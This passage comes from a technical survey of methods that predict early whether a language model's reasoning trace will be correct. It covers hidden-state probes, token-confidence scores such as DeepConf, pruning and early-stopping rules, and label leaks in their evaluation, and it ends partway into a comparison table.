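David attributes the fall in AUROC at longer prefixes to a change in the sample. Short traces on easy problems had already ended, leaving mostly long traces on hard ones. Each point on a curve of AUROC against prefix length therefore covers a different set of questions, unless the researcher keeps the set fixed.

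### When the token limit decides the label

David limited each trace to 512 new tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit. David does not explain how traces were labelled if they were cut off before giving an answer. The success rates imply about 621 incorrect answers. If all 566 traces counted as incorrect, they would make up 91% of the failures, and the probe would mostly be predicting which problems need more than 512 tokens. Some of the 566 were probably counted as correct, because David also tested the probe at 512 tokens, and computing AUROC there requires both correct and incorrect examples.

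Other results suggest that Qwen3-8B could have solved many of the hard problems it failed in David's experiment if the token limit had been higher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 97.4% for the model in reasoning mode on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. In *SAT* (2026), a paper on shortening traces, the model averaged 5,166 tokens on those problems, about ten times David's limit.

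Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, show how strongly such a limit can determine the labels. They ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K in reasoning mode, also with a limit of 512 tokens. Only 37.4% of the traces finished, and 99.0% of those gave the correct answer. For the traces that the limit cut off, a program searched the unfinished text for an answer and found the correct one 31.8% of the time. From these figures, 65.0% of correct answers came from finished traces, but only 0.9% of incorrect ones did. A score that recorded only whether a trace would finish would have an AUROC of

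(1 + 0.650 − 0.009) / 2 = 0.82

That is nearly as high as David's 0.84, without any information about the quality of the reasoning. A tight token limit could explain David's figure, but so could differences in question difficulty. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a close reconstruction of David's probe on traces with room for 32,000 tokens reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849 but a within-question AUROC of only 0.496, which is about chance.

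We cannot tell how much the token limit contributed to David's result. Nie and colleagues recorded 18.0% accuracy on MATH-500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens, whereas David's model solved 58.6% of its problems with a limit of 512. Perhaps David's prompt led to unusually short traces, or the grading accepted answers found in unfinished ones.

Raising the token limit reduces the number of traces that are cut off but does not always eliminate them. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tested a distilled reasoning model on 50 problems from MATH-500. A 600-token limit cut off 58% of its traces, and a 4,096-token limit still cut off 22%. Zhang and colleagues allowed 30,000 tokens and discarded the traces that ran longer. This keeps unfinished traces from distorting the labels, but the results then apply only to attempts that finish within the limit, and an operator can't know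 in advance which ones will.

### Why a cut at the answer line is too late

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested early prediction with an unusually wide set of controls. The November 2026 version corrects the claims of earlier versions. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same layers four times for each token, instead of once as in an ordinary model. The probe used hidden states from three layers on all four loops, averaged over the text available to it.

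The main task, Horizon Logic, consists of synthetic logic questions. Each one gives facts, rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown. The prompt tells the model to reason briefly and end with a line that starts with "FINAL ANSWER:".

Cutting the text just before the answer line may not test prediction, because the reasoning often contains the conclusion already. Kirin's earlier versions made this cut, and a probe that read the text before it had an AUROC of 0.782 on a set of 599 questions. Of 1,557 answers to another set of questions, 56% had stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe might have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The cut could also come too early, because the model sometimes wrote an empty answer line before it started to reason.

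On GSM8K, Kirin originally cut the text at the answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. This hid the correct number from the probe, but it made the text's length depend on whether the model had reached that number, and therefore on the label. The token limit also distorted the labels. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of the answers that a program could read when the limit was 448.

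### An answer-free test

For the new test, Kirin generated four answers to each of 599 Horizon Logic questions and read only the beginning of each one. A detector searched the prefix for any stated answer, including:

- an option after the final-answer marker or in a box
- phrases such as "the answer is C" or "the statement is True"
- a line containing only an option
- the question's own statement, repeated after a word such as "therefore".

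A restated list of options or an empty answer line did not count as a stated answer. Kirin fixed the detector and all thresholds before generating any data. Kirin also chose the prefix length without using correctness labels, taking the longest cut at which at least 75% of the training responses still contained no stated answer, which was 48 tokens. Kirin then read 20 of the prefixes and found no stated answer in any.

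The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758 on answer-free prefixes from held-out questions, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. The 95% interval for the difference is wide (0.129 to 0.365) because only 45 of the 412 answers were incorrect. The detector later turned out to miss an answer format that used bold text, but removing the affected answers slightly increased the difference.

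Every prefix is cut at 48 tokens, so the probe cannot use prefix length. Kirin also left out the 22.7% of answers that a program could not read, most of which had probably run out of tokens. The AUROC of 0.758 therefore does not come from predicting which attempts will run out. Leaving out these answers also means that the test does not measure how well a probe would catch such attempts, which an operator would want to stop.

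### How much question features explain

Token confidence is a weak baseline because it contains little information about how hard the question is. On the same answers, prompt length and the number of proof steps alone reached an AUROC of 0.686.

Kirin therefore ran a second test, with the analysis fixed in advance, on 1,164 new questions that needed three or four proof steps. The stronger baseline combined token confidence with six question features: prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. An operator would not know the correct option, but including it is a fair control because the hidden states contain information about it. The probe could use that information to predict success if the model were more accurate on questions with one answer, such as "true", than another.

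The table shows AUROC after 48 tokens on the 1,164 questions.

| Baseline | Baseline alone | Probe alone | Both | Gain over baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| The same, plus the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

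The question features predicted correctness about as well as the probe. Adding the probe to these features improved prediction by about 0.05, but the interval includes zero, so the result counts as unresolved under the plan. The result also depended on how the code grouped questions for cross-validation, which it left partly to chance. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random groupings.

In the first row of the table, the combined score is the same as the probe's because Kirin's original method compressed the thousands of hidden-state values and the few baseline features together, which left the baseline features with almost no weight. For the other two rows, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and then added the baseline features.

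### Two answers to the same question

The question features are the same for every attempt at a question, so they cannot explain why one attempt is correct and another is not. The held-out questions included 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, from 43 questions. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of these pairs (95% interval, 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence and question features combined. Across all 237 such pairs in the set of 1,164 questions, the correct answer scored higher in 71% when each answer was scored by a probe not trained on its question.

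This is direct evidence that the first 48 tokens can contain information about a particular attempt. The probe may be detecting something quite simple. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect attempt gave its final answer after fewer tokens than the correct one. The probe ranked those pairs correctly 76% of the time. In the other 52 pairs, it was right only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

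The model almost always committed to an answer after the 48 tokens, so the probe was not detecting the commitment directly. It may have detected signs that the model was going to answer quickly, and quick answers were more often wrong on this task. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it is exploratory. A probe that depends on this pattern would fail on a task where quick answers are usually right.

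The visible text contained much the same information. A simple classifier based on words and short character sequences ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model that processes text but does not generate it, ranked 72% correctly, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B ranked 62% correctly.

The comparison was less stable on the original 599 questions, where DeBERTa's pooled AUROC was 0.770, slightly above the probe's 0.758. Those scores used labels based on the model's last answer, but the model often kept writing after it had first answered. When Kirin relabelled each attempt by its first answer, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777. Only 29 incorrect held-out answers remained after relabelling, and neither comparison is enough to establish which method is better.

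For this task, an operator may not need access to hidden states. A text classifier also works when the model is available only through a commercial service. In the mathematics experiments by Afzal and colleagues, by contrast, the probe did better than a text classifier before generation began.

### GSM8K and a second checkpoint

Kirin repeated the test on 2,000 GSM8K problems, reading the first 96 tokens. Adding hidden states to token confidence and problem features raised the pooled AUROC by 0.059 (interval −0.039 to 0.156). Within questions, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%), which is compatible with either no signal or a modest one. The model got about 95% of its readable answers right, so there were few failures to learn from. On these problems, how early the model committed to an answer also did little to predict whether it was correct.

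The result for a related version of the model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, was also inconclusive on the 1,164 logic questions. The label-free rule set the cut at 32 tokens, and the probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval from 46% to 67%. Many of these 32-token prefixes contained hardly any reasoning because the model began by adding invented options to the prompt's list. Only 47% of its attempts gave a final answer. The positive within-question result therefore comes from one small model and one kind of synthetic puzzle.

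Kirin also used an early score to choose among attempts. For each of 180 difficult logic questions, a policy started six attempts, kept the two that scored highest after 80 tokens, let both finish, and returned the higher-scoring one. The scores came from a different probe, trained to rank finished answers. The returned answer was correct for 45.6% of questions, compared with 40.6% when the same probe chose among three complete attempts. The interval for this difference runs from −2.2 to 12.2 points. The policy also generated slightly more text, 868 tokens per question compared with 814.

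The looped design let researchers see where such information develops within the computation for a single token. On a separate task, ranking finished candidate answers, a probe at the eighth layer picked one of the best candidates 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. Chance was 28%. This kind of probe also worked on an ordinary transformer, so the signal does not depend on looping.

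### A checklist of leaks

An answer detector has to catch wrong answers as well as right ones. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how one model's reasoning helps another, looks for the earliest segment of a trace that states the correct answer. It matches the number for AIME problems and uses a judge model where the wording of answers can vary. This search would be unsuitable for predicting correctness because it would leave in prefixes that state a wrong answer, so the filtering would depend on the outcome being predicted.

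Leaks can also arise when researchers divide the data. In an earlier paper, Kirin built several examples from each question and split them at random, so examples from the same question appeared in both the training and test sets. A probe can then score well by recognising the question. Zhang and colleagues split their chunks at random when choosing probe settings, but their final test used separate questions, so this error does not affect their reported results.

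| Leak | How it can raise the score | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answers | The probe checks an answer that is already in the prefix | Search for right and wrong answers in every format, and read a sample of prefixes by hand |
| A cut that depends on the correct answer | The length or content of the prefix reveals the label | Choose the cut without using labels or reference answers |
| Length | The probe uses the length of the prefix, or a position such as "halfway" that requires knowing when the trace will end | Read at fixed token counts and report how well length predicts correctness by itself |
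| Token limits | Unfinished attempts count as wrong, so the probe predicts which traces will be long | Report how many traces hit the limit and how they were labelled, then repeat the test with a higher limit |
| Shared questions across splits | The probe recognises questions from its training set | Keep all attempts and chunks from one question in the same split |

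## Token confidence as a long reasoning trace unfolds

First-token confidence uses the probabilities at one position. In a long reasoning trace, an operator can compute a similar score at each token without training a probe or reading hidden states.

### Scores for tokens and windows

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use self-certainty as the token confidence at position i, usually with K = 20:

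Cᵢ = −(1/K) Σⱼ log pᵢ(j)

Nineteen of the score's 20 terms come from alternatives to the most likely token, so the score mostly measures how improbable those alternatives are. If 20 tokens are equally likely, the score is log 20, or 3.0. If one token has nearly all the probability and the other 19 each have a probability of one in a hundred million, the score is 17.5.

Token confidence jumps up and down from one word to the next, so Fu and colleagues average it over a sliding window of the last n tokens. They then take the lowest window so far:

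Gₜ = (1/n) Σ Cᵢ, summing over the tokens i = t − n + 1, …, t

Lₜ = the smallest of Gₙ, …, Gₜ

In an invented example, eight tokens have confidences of 18, 17, 16, 17, 12, 10, 11 and 17. Averages over a sliding window of four tokens are 17, 15.5, 13.75, 12.5 and 12.5, with a minimum of 12.5. The average over the whole trace is 14.75, which partly hides the drop after the fourth token. Fu and colleagues argue that such a drop often marks the point where the reasoning breaks down.

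### Deep Think with Confidence

Their method, DeepConf, builds on majority voting, in which a model attempts a question many times and returns the most common answer. The version that stops traces early works as follows:

1. Generate 16 complete traces as a warm-up and record the lowest window of each, using windows of 2,048 tokens.
2. Set a threshold that only the top 10% of these traces pass (the strict setting) or that the top 90% pass (the lenient setting).
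3. Start new traces, and stop each one as soon as its current window average falls below the threshold.
4. Let every finished trace that passes the threshold vote for its answer, with its confidence as the weight.
5. Stop sampling when one answer has 95% of the total weight, or when the number of attempts reaches a limit of up to 512.

The limit applies to attempted traces, and the number that finish varies between questions. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses a version of the same rule, therefore distinguishes attempted traces from completed ones.

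Suppose ten warm-up traces have lowest window averages of 11.2, 12.0, 12.4, 12.9, 13.1, 13.5, 13.8, 14.2, 14.6 and 15.1. The lenient setting puts the threshold at 12.0, so the eight-token trace above runs to its end. The strict setting puts it at 15.1, so the same trace stops at its sixth token, when the window average drops to 13.75.

Suppose that, in the lenient setting, seven of the nine remaining warm-up traces answer 42, while the new trace and the two warm-up traces with the lowest confidence answer 36. The weights add up to 97.2 for 42 and 36.9 for 36. Sampling continues because 42 has only 72% of the total weight. An unweighted count would have given it 70%.

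Weights this similar barely affect the vote, so accuracy depends on which traces the threshold removes. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on 512 finished traces. Across 23 pairings of model and question set, weighting votes by each trace's lowest-confidence window left average accuracy at 83.0%, the same as ordinary majority voting. Keeping only the top 10% of traces raised it to 84.4%.

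### Accuracy and savings in 2025

The table compares DeepConf with a majority vote over 512 complete traces. All the models are open and were released in 2025. HMMT and AIME are mathematics competitions.

| Model and questions | Majority vote | Lenient setting | Tokens saved | Strict setting | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 59.0% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
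| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% | 23.5% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 82.8% | 28.1% | 78.1% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 56.0% | 89.5% | 66.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% | 56.0% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 32.0% | 92.0% | 76.2% |

The strict setting saves more but is riskier. On some questions the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer, and the filter removes the traces that could have outvoted them. Each competition has only 30 problems, so even DeepSeek-8B's 5.8-point gain on AIME 2024 is fewer than two problems.

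Much of the token saving comes from the consensus rule in step 5, which does not depend on predicting failure. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the full vote used 200 million tokens. Stopping low-confidence traces reduced this to 194 million in the lenient setting and 140 million in the strict one. Adding the consensus rule reduced the totals further, to 88 million in the lenient setting and 66 million in the strict one. An ordinary majority vote could also stop once its answers agree, so comparing against 512 complete traces overstates how many tokens the confidence score saves.

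The stopping score can be computed mid-trace, but its first full window ends only at token 2,048. The paper's highest result, 99.9% for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, involved no early prediction because it used the average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens of finished traces. Fu and colleagues also scored traces by their first tenth alone. Keeping the top 10% by that score lowered average accuracy from 83.0% to 81.9%, while scoring by the last tenth raised it to 84.6%. They suggest that the opening of a trace mostly restates the problem and plans an approach.

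### Low confidence or a long trace

Confidence in the lowest window can only stay the same or fall as a trace grows, so a long trace tends to score lower than a short one even if its reasoning is no worse. Mallappa (2026) tested how much this matters in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, using 16 traces per problem from a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives within-question AUROC for traces that reached an answer.

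| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window of 2,048 tokens | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shortest trace ranked first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, what remained was no better than chance.

The effect also appears within a single trace, where nothing else differs. As MATH-500 prefixes grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in their lowest window fell by an average of 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidences, it fell by only 0.15. Averaging 2,048 unrelated values cancels most of their variation, but real confidence drifts slowly over long stretches, so averaging removes less of its variation. In artificial signals that were random apart from the same slow drifts, the lowest window fell by 1.10. Slow drift could therefore explain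 the fall in real traces without any breakdown in reasoning.

Mallappa also simulated early stopping with four warm-up traces per problem. Neither a DeepConf-style threshold nor a standard statistical test for a sudden drop in confidence did better than sampling fewer traces with the same compute.

These results weaken the case for using the lowest window, but they don't show whether it would help with larger models and harder problems. Among traces with answers, 44% on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than one window, so their score was just their average confidence. Only 31 MATH-500 problems had both correct and incorrect answers. The majority vote was already right on 92.0% of the MATH-500 problems, and at least one trace was right on 92.5%, so even perfect selection could have gained only half a percentage point.

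### Prefix-Guided Sampling

Comparing traces after the same number of tokens avoids most of the length problem. Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026), in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*, did this with 512 traces per question on four mathematics competitions. To see when correct and incorrect traces begin to differ, they centred each trace's score at a given token position by subtracting the average score at that position over all traces for the same question. If the traces average 14.0 at token 3,000 and one of them scores 14.3, its centred score is 0.3. This removes the effect of the question's difficulty and any rise or fall that all its traces share.

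For Qwen3-8B, the centred scores of correct and incorrect traces were almost identical at the start. A gap appeared at about 2,000 tokens, widened until about 12,000, and was larger still near the end of the traces. The next table shows how well DeepConf's token confidence ranked attempts at the same question, measured by within-question AUROC. The early score averages the first 4,096 tokens, about a fifth of a typical trace, and the late score averages the last 2,048.

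| Model and questions | First 4,096 tokens | Last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Llama-Nemotron-4B, mathematics | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Llama-Nemotron-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.54 | 0.58 |

An AUROC of 0.54 is far too weak to condemn any single trace. Prefix-Guided Sampling, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, uses it to choose among many. It generates a large number of prefixes of k tokens, ranks them by confidence, completes only the top fraction α, and lets the completed traces vote. With a budget of B tokens and an average trace length of T, the number of completed traces is

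αB / (k + α(T − k))

The main tests used k = 4,096 and α = 0.3. With a million tokens, Qwen3-8B can generate either 54 complete traces or about 119 prefixes, 36 of which it continues to the end.

A vote can amplify a weak ranking. Take a question on which half the traces are correct and the rest all give the same wrong answer. If the scores of correct and incorrect traces follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.54 means that about 54% of the traces in the top 30% are correct. Count each correct trace as +1 and each incorrect one as −1, and let μ be their mean and σ their standard deviation. The chance that a vote among M traces is right is then roughly

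Φ(√M · μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 36 traces, μ = 0.08 and σ close to 1, the result is Φ(0.48), or 68%. Without pruning, the vote would be right half the time, however many traces took part.

The same small shift makes almost no difference to a question on which 80% or 20% of the traces are correct, because the outcome of the vote is already nearly certain. Ren and colleagues found that confidence scores changed accuracy mainly on questions with a close vote.

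The next table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy with a budget of a million tokens per question. Both confidence methods use Borda voting, which weights each trace by its rank.

| Questions | Majority vote | Confidence vote | Confidence vote with early pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 79.4% | 78.8% | 79.9% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 79.9% | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 57.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| CMIMC 2025 | 56.3% | 60.7% | 63.4% |

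Pruning added 1.0 to 2.6 points. On AIME 2025, however, an older method that stops sampling early reached 81.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, pruning with a closely related score raised accuracy from 70.3% to 70.5%, below the 70.8% from a plain majority vote.

Pruning also matched the accuracy of the same vote without pruning while using fewer tokens in 54 of 60 combinations of model, questions, score and voting rule. In 27 of them, it needed less than half as many. In a live test on four graphics processors, pruning cut the running time from 58.5 to 40.6 minutes, even though it generated 8% more tokens. The pruned version had fewer long traces, which take up memory for as long as they run.

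The pruning score is available mid-trace, at token 4,096. The weights in the final vote come from completed traces.

### Reading the end of the trajectory

DeepConf reduces thousands of token confidences to one number. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) instead trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on the sequence of confidences. It uses the last 2,048 confidences of a trace, without the question or the text, to predict whether the final answer is correct. Its score is available only once the trace is complete.

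With 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, weighting votes by NeuralConf instead of using majority voting raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Each test set had 300 questions, so each gain amounts to about one or two questions.

The same experiments show that strict filtering depends on having many traces. Keeping the top 10% by average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens left about 13 traces to vote, and accuracy on the MMLU questions fell to 74.7%. The same filter left about 51 traces in Fu and colleagues' tests.

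Liu and colleagues also trained networks on either the beginning or the end of each trace, using the same number of tokens. The end generally predicted correctness better, and short windows taken at different points showed the same trend. This agrees with the weak early scores that Fu and colleagues and Ren and colleagues found, and shows that the pattern held even with a learned model.

### Backtracking in the visible text

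Mallappa found that token confidence drops sharply at words such as "wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens, in both correct and incorrect traces, so a single drop of this kind is poor evidence that a trace is failing. On MATH-500, incorrect traces contained slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in correct traces.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied how backtracks cluster. They collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems and had the same model score how strongly each line retracted or redid earlier work. They counted two or more strong backtracks as a burst if each started within 500 words of the one before.

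On AIME 2024, the first strong backtrack typically came after about 2,500 words in correct traces and 3,500 in incorrect ones. But incorrect traces averaged 4.0 bursts, compared with 1.2 for correct ones, largely because incorrect traces were about 2.6 times as long. In the last twentieth of a trace, which an operator can locate only after the trace has ended, strong backtracks made up about 10% of the lines in incorrect traces and under 2% in correct ones. Length alone does not explain this difference.

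Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained a rule to drop unfinished traces that look likely to fail, based only on what has been generated so far. They tested it by replaying finished traces. The table compares its results on AIME 2024 with those of a rule that drops every trace longer than the given number of words.

| Words | Accuracy of kept traces, backtracking rule | Traces dropped by that rule | Accuracy of kept traces, length limit |
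|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 0% | 73.2% |
| 2,000 | 73.5% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| 5,000 | 68.2% | 64.6% | 45.7% |
| 8,000 | 73.9% | 42.7% | 71.9% |
| 12,000 | 79.4% | 26.8% | 80.6% |

The paper emphasises that the backtracking rule did much better than the length limit at 2,000 to 8,000 words. But compared with no filter, the rule gained less than one point at 2,000 and 8,000 words and lost five points at 5,000. Dropping traces at random would have done about as well. At 12,000 words the rule helped, but the length limit helped slightly more.

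The very low accuracy figures for short limits probably result from how the paper averages, and they are not evidence that short traces are usually wrong. An accuracy of 10.0% corresponds to three of the 30 problems, as if each problem with no trace under 2,000 words counted as zero.

### The opening tokens of a debate

Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied much shorter texts and found token confidence more informative near the beginning. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, they had two copies of GPT-4o-mini argue about student essays. The Advocate described an essay's strengths and the Skeptic its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini then graded each argument on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and cited evidence.

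The confidence scores came from the log probabilities of the tokens each copy wrote. The range of these values over the first three tokens was the best predictor of the grades for the Skeptic on both sets of essays and for the Advocate on one, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.37. For the Advocate on the other set, the best predictor was the median over the full response, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.39.

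The three-token score is available almost immediately, but Keramati and colleagues chose it from many candidate scores after seeing which did best, which makes the correlations look stronger than they would be on new essays. The score was used to predict another model's ratings of arguments, most of which were top marks. The study does not test whether early tokens predict a correct answer, so it does not conflict with the weak early signal in long mathematical traces.

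### Choosing among traces and abstaining on one

Choosing among many traces for one question requires only a ranking, so a given score doesn't have to mean the same thing for every question. DeepConf's threshold is also relative, since it comes from warm-up traces on the same question. A window average of 12.5 may be poor for an easy question and good for a hard one, and the warm-up traces show how it compares for that question. This comparison requires generating 16 complete traces first.

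With a single trace, there is nothing to compare the score with. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and abstaining is worth 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability p of being correct satisfies

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, p must exceed 0.8. A token confidence of 12.5 is not a probability, so the operator needs graded answers to find out how often traces with that score are correct. Traces with that score must also be correct about as often on new questions. Perfectly ranking the traces within each question would not be enough, because one trace would still rank first when all of them are wrong.

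A confidence threshold set on one source of questions may not work on another, even when the score is a probability. *LEV* (2026) studies looped models that can stop after fewer passes through their layers. When LEV-2.6B stopped after its first step, its answers were 94.8% correct on the questions used for calibration but only 78.9% correct on a transfer set, at almost the same confidence. The paper instead chooses the threshold on ungraded requests from the new source, based on how often the early answer agrees with the one the model gives at full depth. The operator therefore still has to run a sample of new requests at full depth before relying on the early score.

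## Interrupting the reasoning to ask for an answer

Token confidence measures how predictable the reasoning text is, but text that leads to a wrong answer can be just as predictable. A more direct approach is to pause the reasoning and have the model answer.

### How a trial answer works

1. Pause the model at a chosen point, such as every few hundred tokens or whenever it writes "Wait".
2. Copy the prefix and append a fixed phrase, such as "The final answer is".
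3. Generate a few tokens with greedy decoding. These are the trial answer.
4. Score the trial answer.
5. If the score meets the stopping rule, return the trial answer. Otherwise, discard the copy and let the model continue from the original prefix.

*Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) scores a trial answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the same measure Kim and Kang used for finished answers. Suppose the trial answer is 109, with one token per digit and probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.85. Their product is 0.75, and its cube root is 0.91. If the threshold is 0.95, the model keeps reasoning. If the probabilities at the next pause are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, the score is 0.98 and the reasoning stops. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens.

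Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give a real example. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. The correct answer is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and gave these trial answers along the way:

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
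| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The first two answers are Allen's current age, so they miss the last step of the problem. A rule that stops when two trial answers in a row agree would return 99 after 128 tokens. Requiring three matching answers in a row gives the correct answer, but only at token 1,024. By then the reasoning and seven trial answers have taken about 1,057 tokens, compared with 1,065 for the full trace and its answer.

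### Stopping rules

DEER (Yang et al., 2025) stops the reasoning when the model's confidence in a trial answer passes a fixed threshold. ES-CoT stops when the same answer keeps recurring, and HALT-CoT stops when the entropy over possible answers is low. EAT measures the entropy right after a marker that ends the reasoning, and stops once this entropy no longer fluctuates much.

These rules can stop a trace that has reached an answer, but a trace that never becomes confident runs to the end. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, designed CoDE-Stop to catch both kinds. It stops when trial-answer confidence passes a threshold, which reaches 0.95 by the second check, or when too many steps have looked unstable. To judge a step, it extends the latest change in confidence by one more step:

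predicted next confidence = 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁

A step counts as unstable if the prediction is below 0.55. A fall from 0.70 to 0.60 gives a prediction of 0.50, so the step is unstable, whereas a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 gives 0.80. Earlier unstable steps count for more. At token 4,000, an unstable step at token 1,000 has a weight of log 4 + 1, or about 2.4, and one at the current token has a weight of 1.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. Answer Convergence is another rule that stops when trial answers repeat.

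| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Total with trial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 78.4% | 8,344 | 8,344 |
| DEER | 77.4% | 6,176 | 6,294 |
| EAT | 73.6% | 6,547 | 6,777 |
| Answer Convergence | 51.1% | 2,051 | 3,191 |
| CoDE-Stop | 76.9% | 5,865 | 5,960 |

Stopping on repeated answers saves the most tokens but lowers accuracy by 27 points, probably because early trial answers often repeat the same mistake, as in the ages problem. CoDE-Stop uses 5% fewer tokens than DEER and is half a point less accurate, so this table does not show that it is better.

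CoDE-Stop does worse on the larger Qwen3-14B, where accuracy falls from 83.3% to 78.1%, and from 65.2% to 54.2% on GPQA-Diamond alone. The paper's headline saving of 25% to 50% matches the average percentage reduction in reasoning tokens on each benchmark. Comparing average totals, including trial answers, gives savings of 19% to 43% across the four models.

Much of CoDE-Stop's instability signal reflects trace length, because the weighted count can only grow. On AIME, Qwen3-4B's incorrect traces averaged more than 25,000 tokens and its correct ones about 12,000. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights so that long traces no longer accumulated higher totals, almost all the savings disappeared. Adding a 40-step limit to DEER also cut much of the computation wasted on incorrect traces, though CoDE-Stop cut more at the same accuracy.

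Results for the same rule can also differ greatly between papers. In the CoDE-Stop experiments, DEER kept Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K at 94.8% with 1,374 reasoning tokens. *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini and colleagues) reports that it reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 84.8% with 580 tokens. The papers presumably pause the model at different points or use different thresholds. In the second paper, DEER also cut an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 89.7% to 47.1%. A phrase that asks for a short final answer may not suit a task whose answer is a program.

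### What trial answers cost

Trial answers that ended at the first line break averaged 4 to 11 tokens in experiments by Dong and colleagues. Without that cut-off, some models added explanations, and their trial answers averaged up to 43 tokens. Pausing at up to 14 points adds only 0.8% to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens if the server keeps its stored computation for the reasoning so far. Badly designed checks can add much more. In the CoDE-Stop comparison, a method called Think or Not shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 21%, but its checks raised the total to 40% above full reasoning.

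The cost also rises if the operator has to send the prefix again for every trial answer and again to resume the reasoning. Dong and colleagues add

p × (tokens sent for trial answers + tokens sent to resume)

to the number of generated tokens, where p is the price of an input token relative to an output token. In the ages problem, a rule that checks at every point and stops at token 768 generates 796 tokens, 25% fewer than full reasoning. With a prompt of 60 tokens, it also sends 3,988 tokens of repeated text. At p = 0.25, a plausible price for a commercial service without caching, the total is equivalent to 1,793 generated tokens, or 68% more than full reasoning.

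The simplest alternative is a fixed budget, which stops every trace after the same number of tokens and asks for one answer. Dong and colleagues compared fixed budgets with rules based on a single signal and with LearnStop, a logistic regression on eight features, including the current token count, trial-answer confidence, how often the answer has repeated, and how often words such as "wait" appear. They tuned each method to lose at most 5% of questions, meaning questions that full reasoning answers correctly and early exit does not. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved in some of the 15 pairings of model and question set.

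| Questions and model | Fixed budget | Single-signal rules | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|
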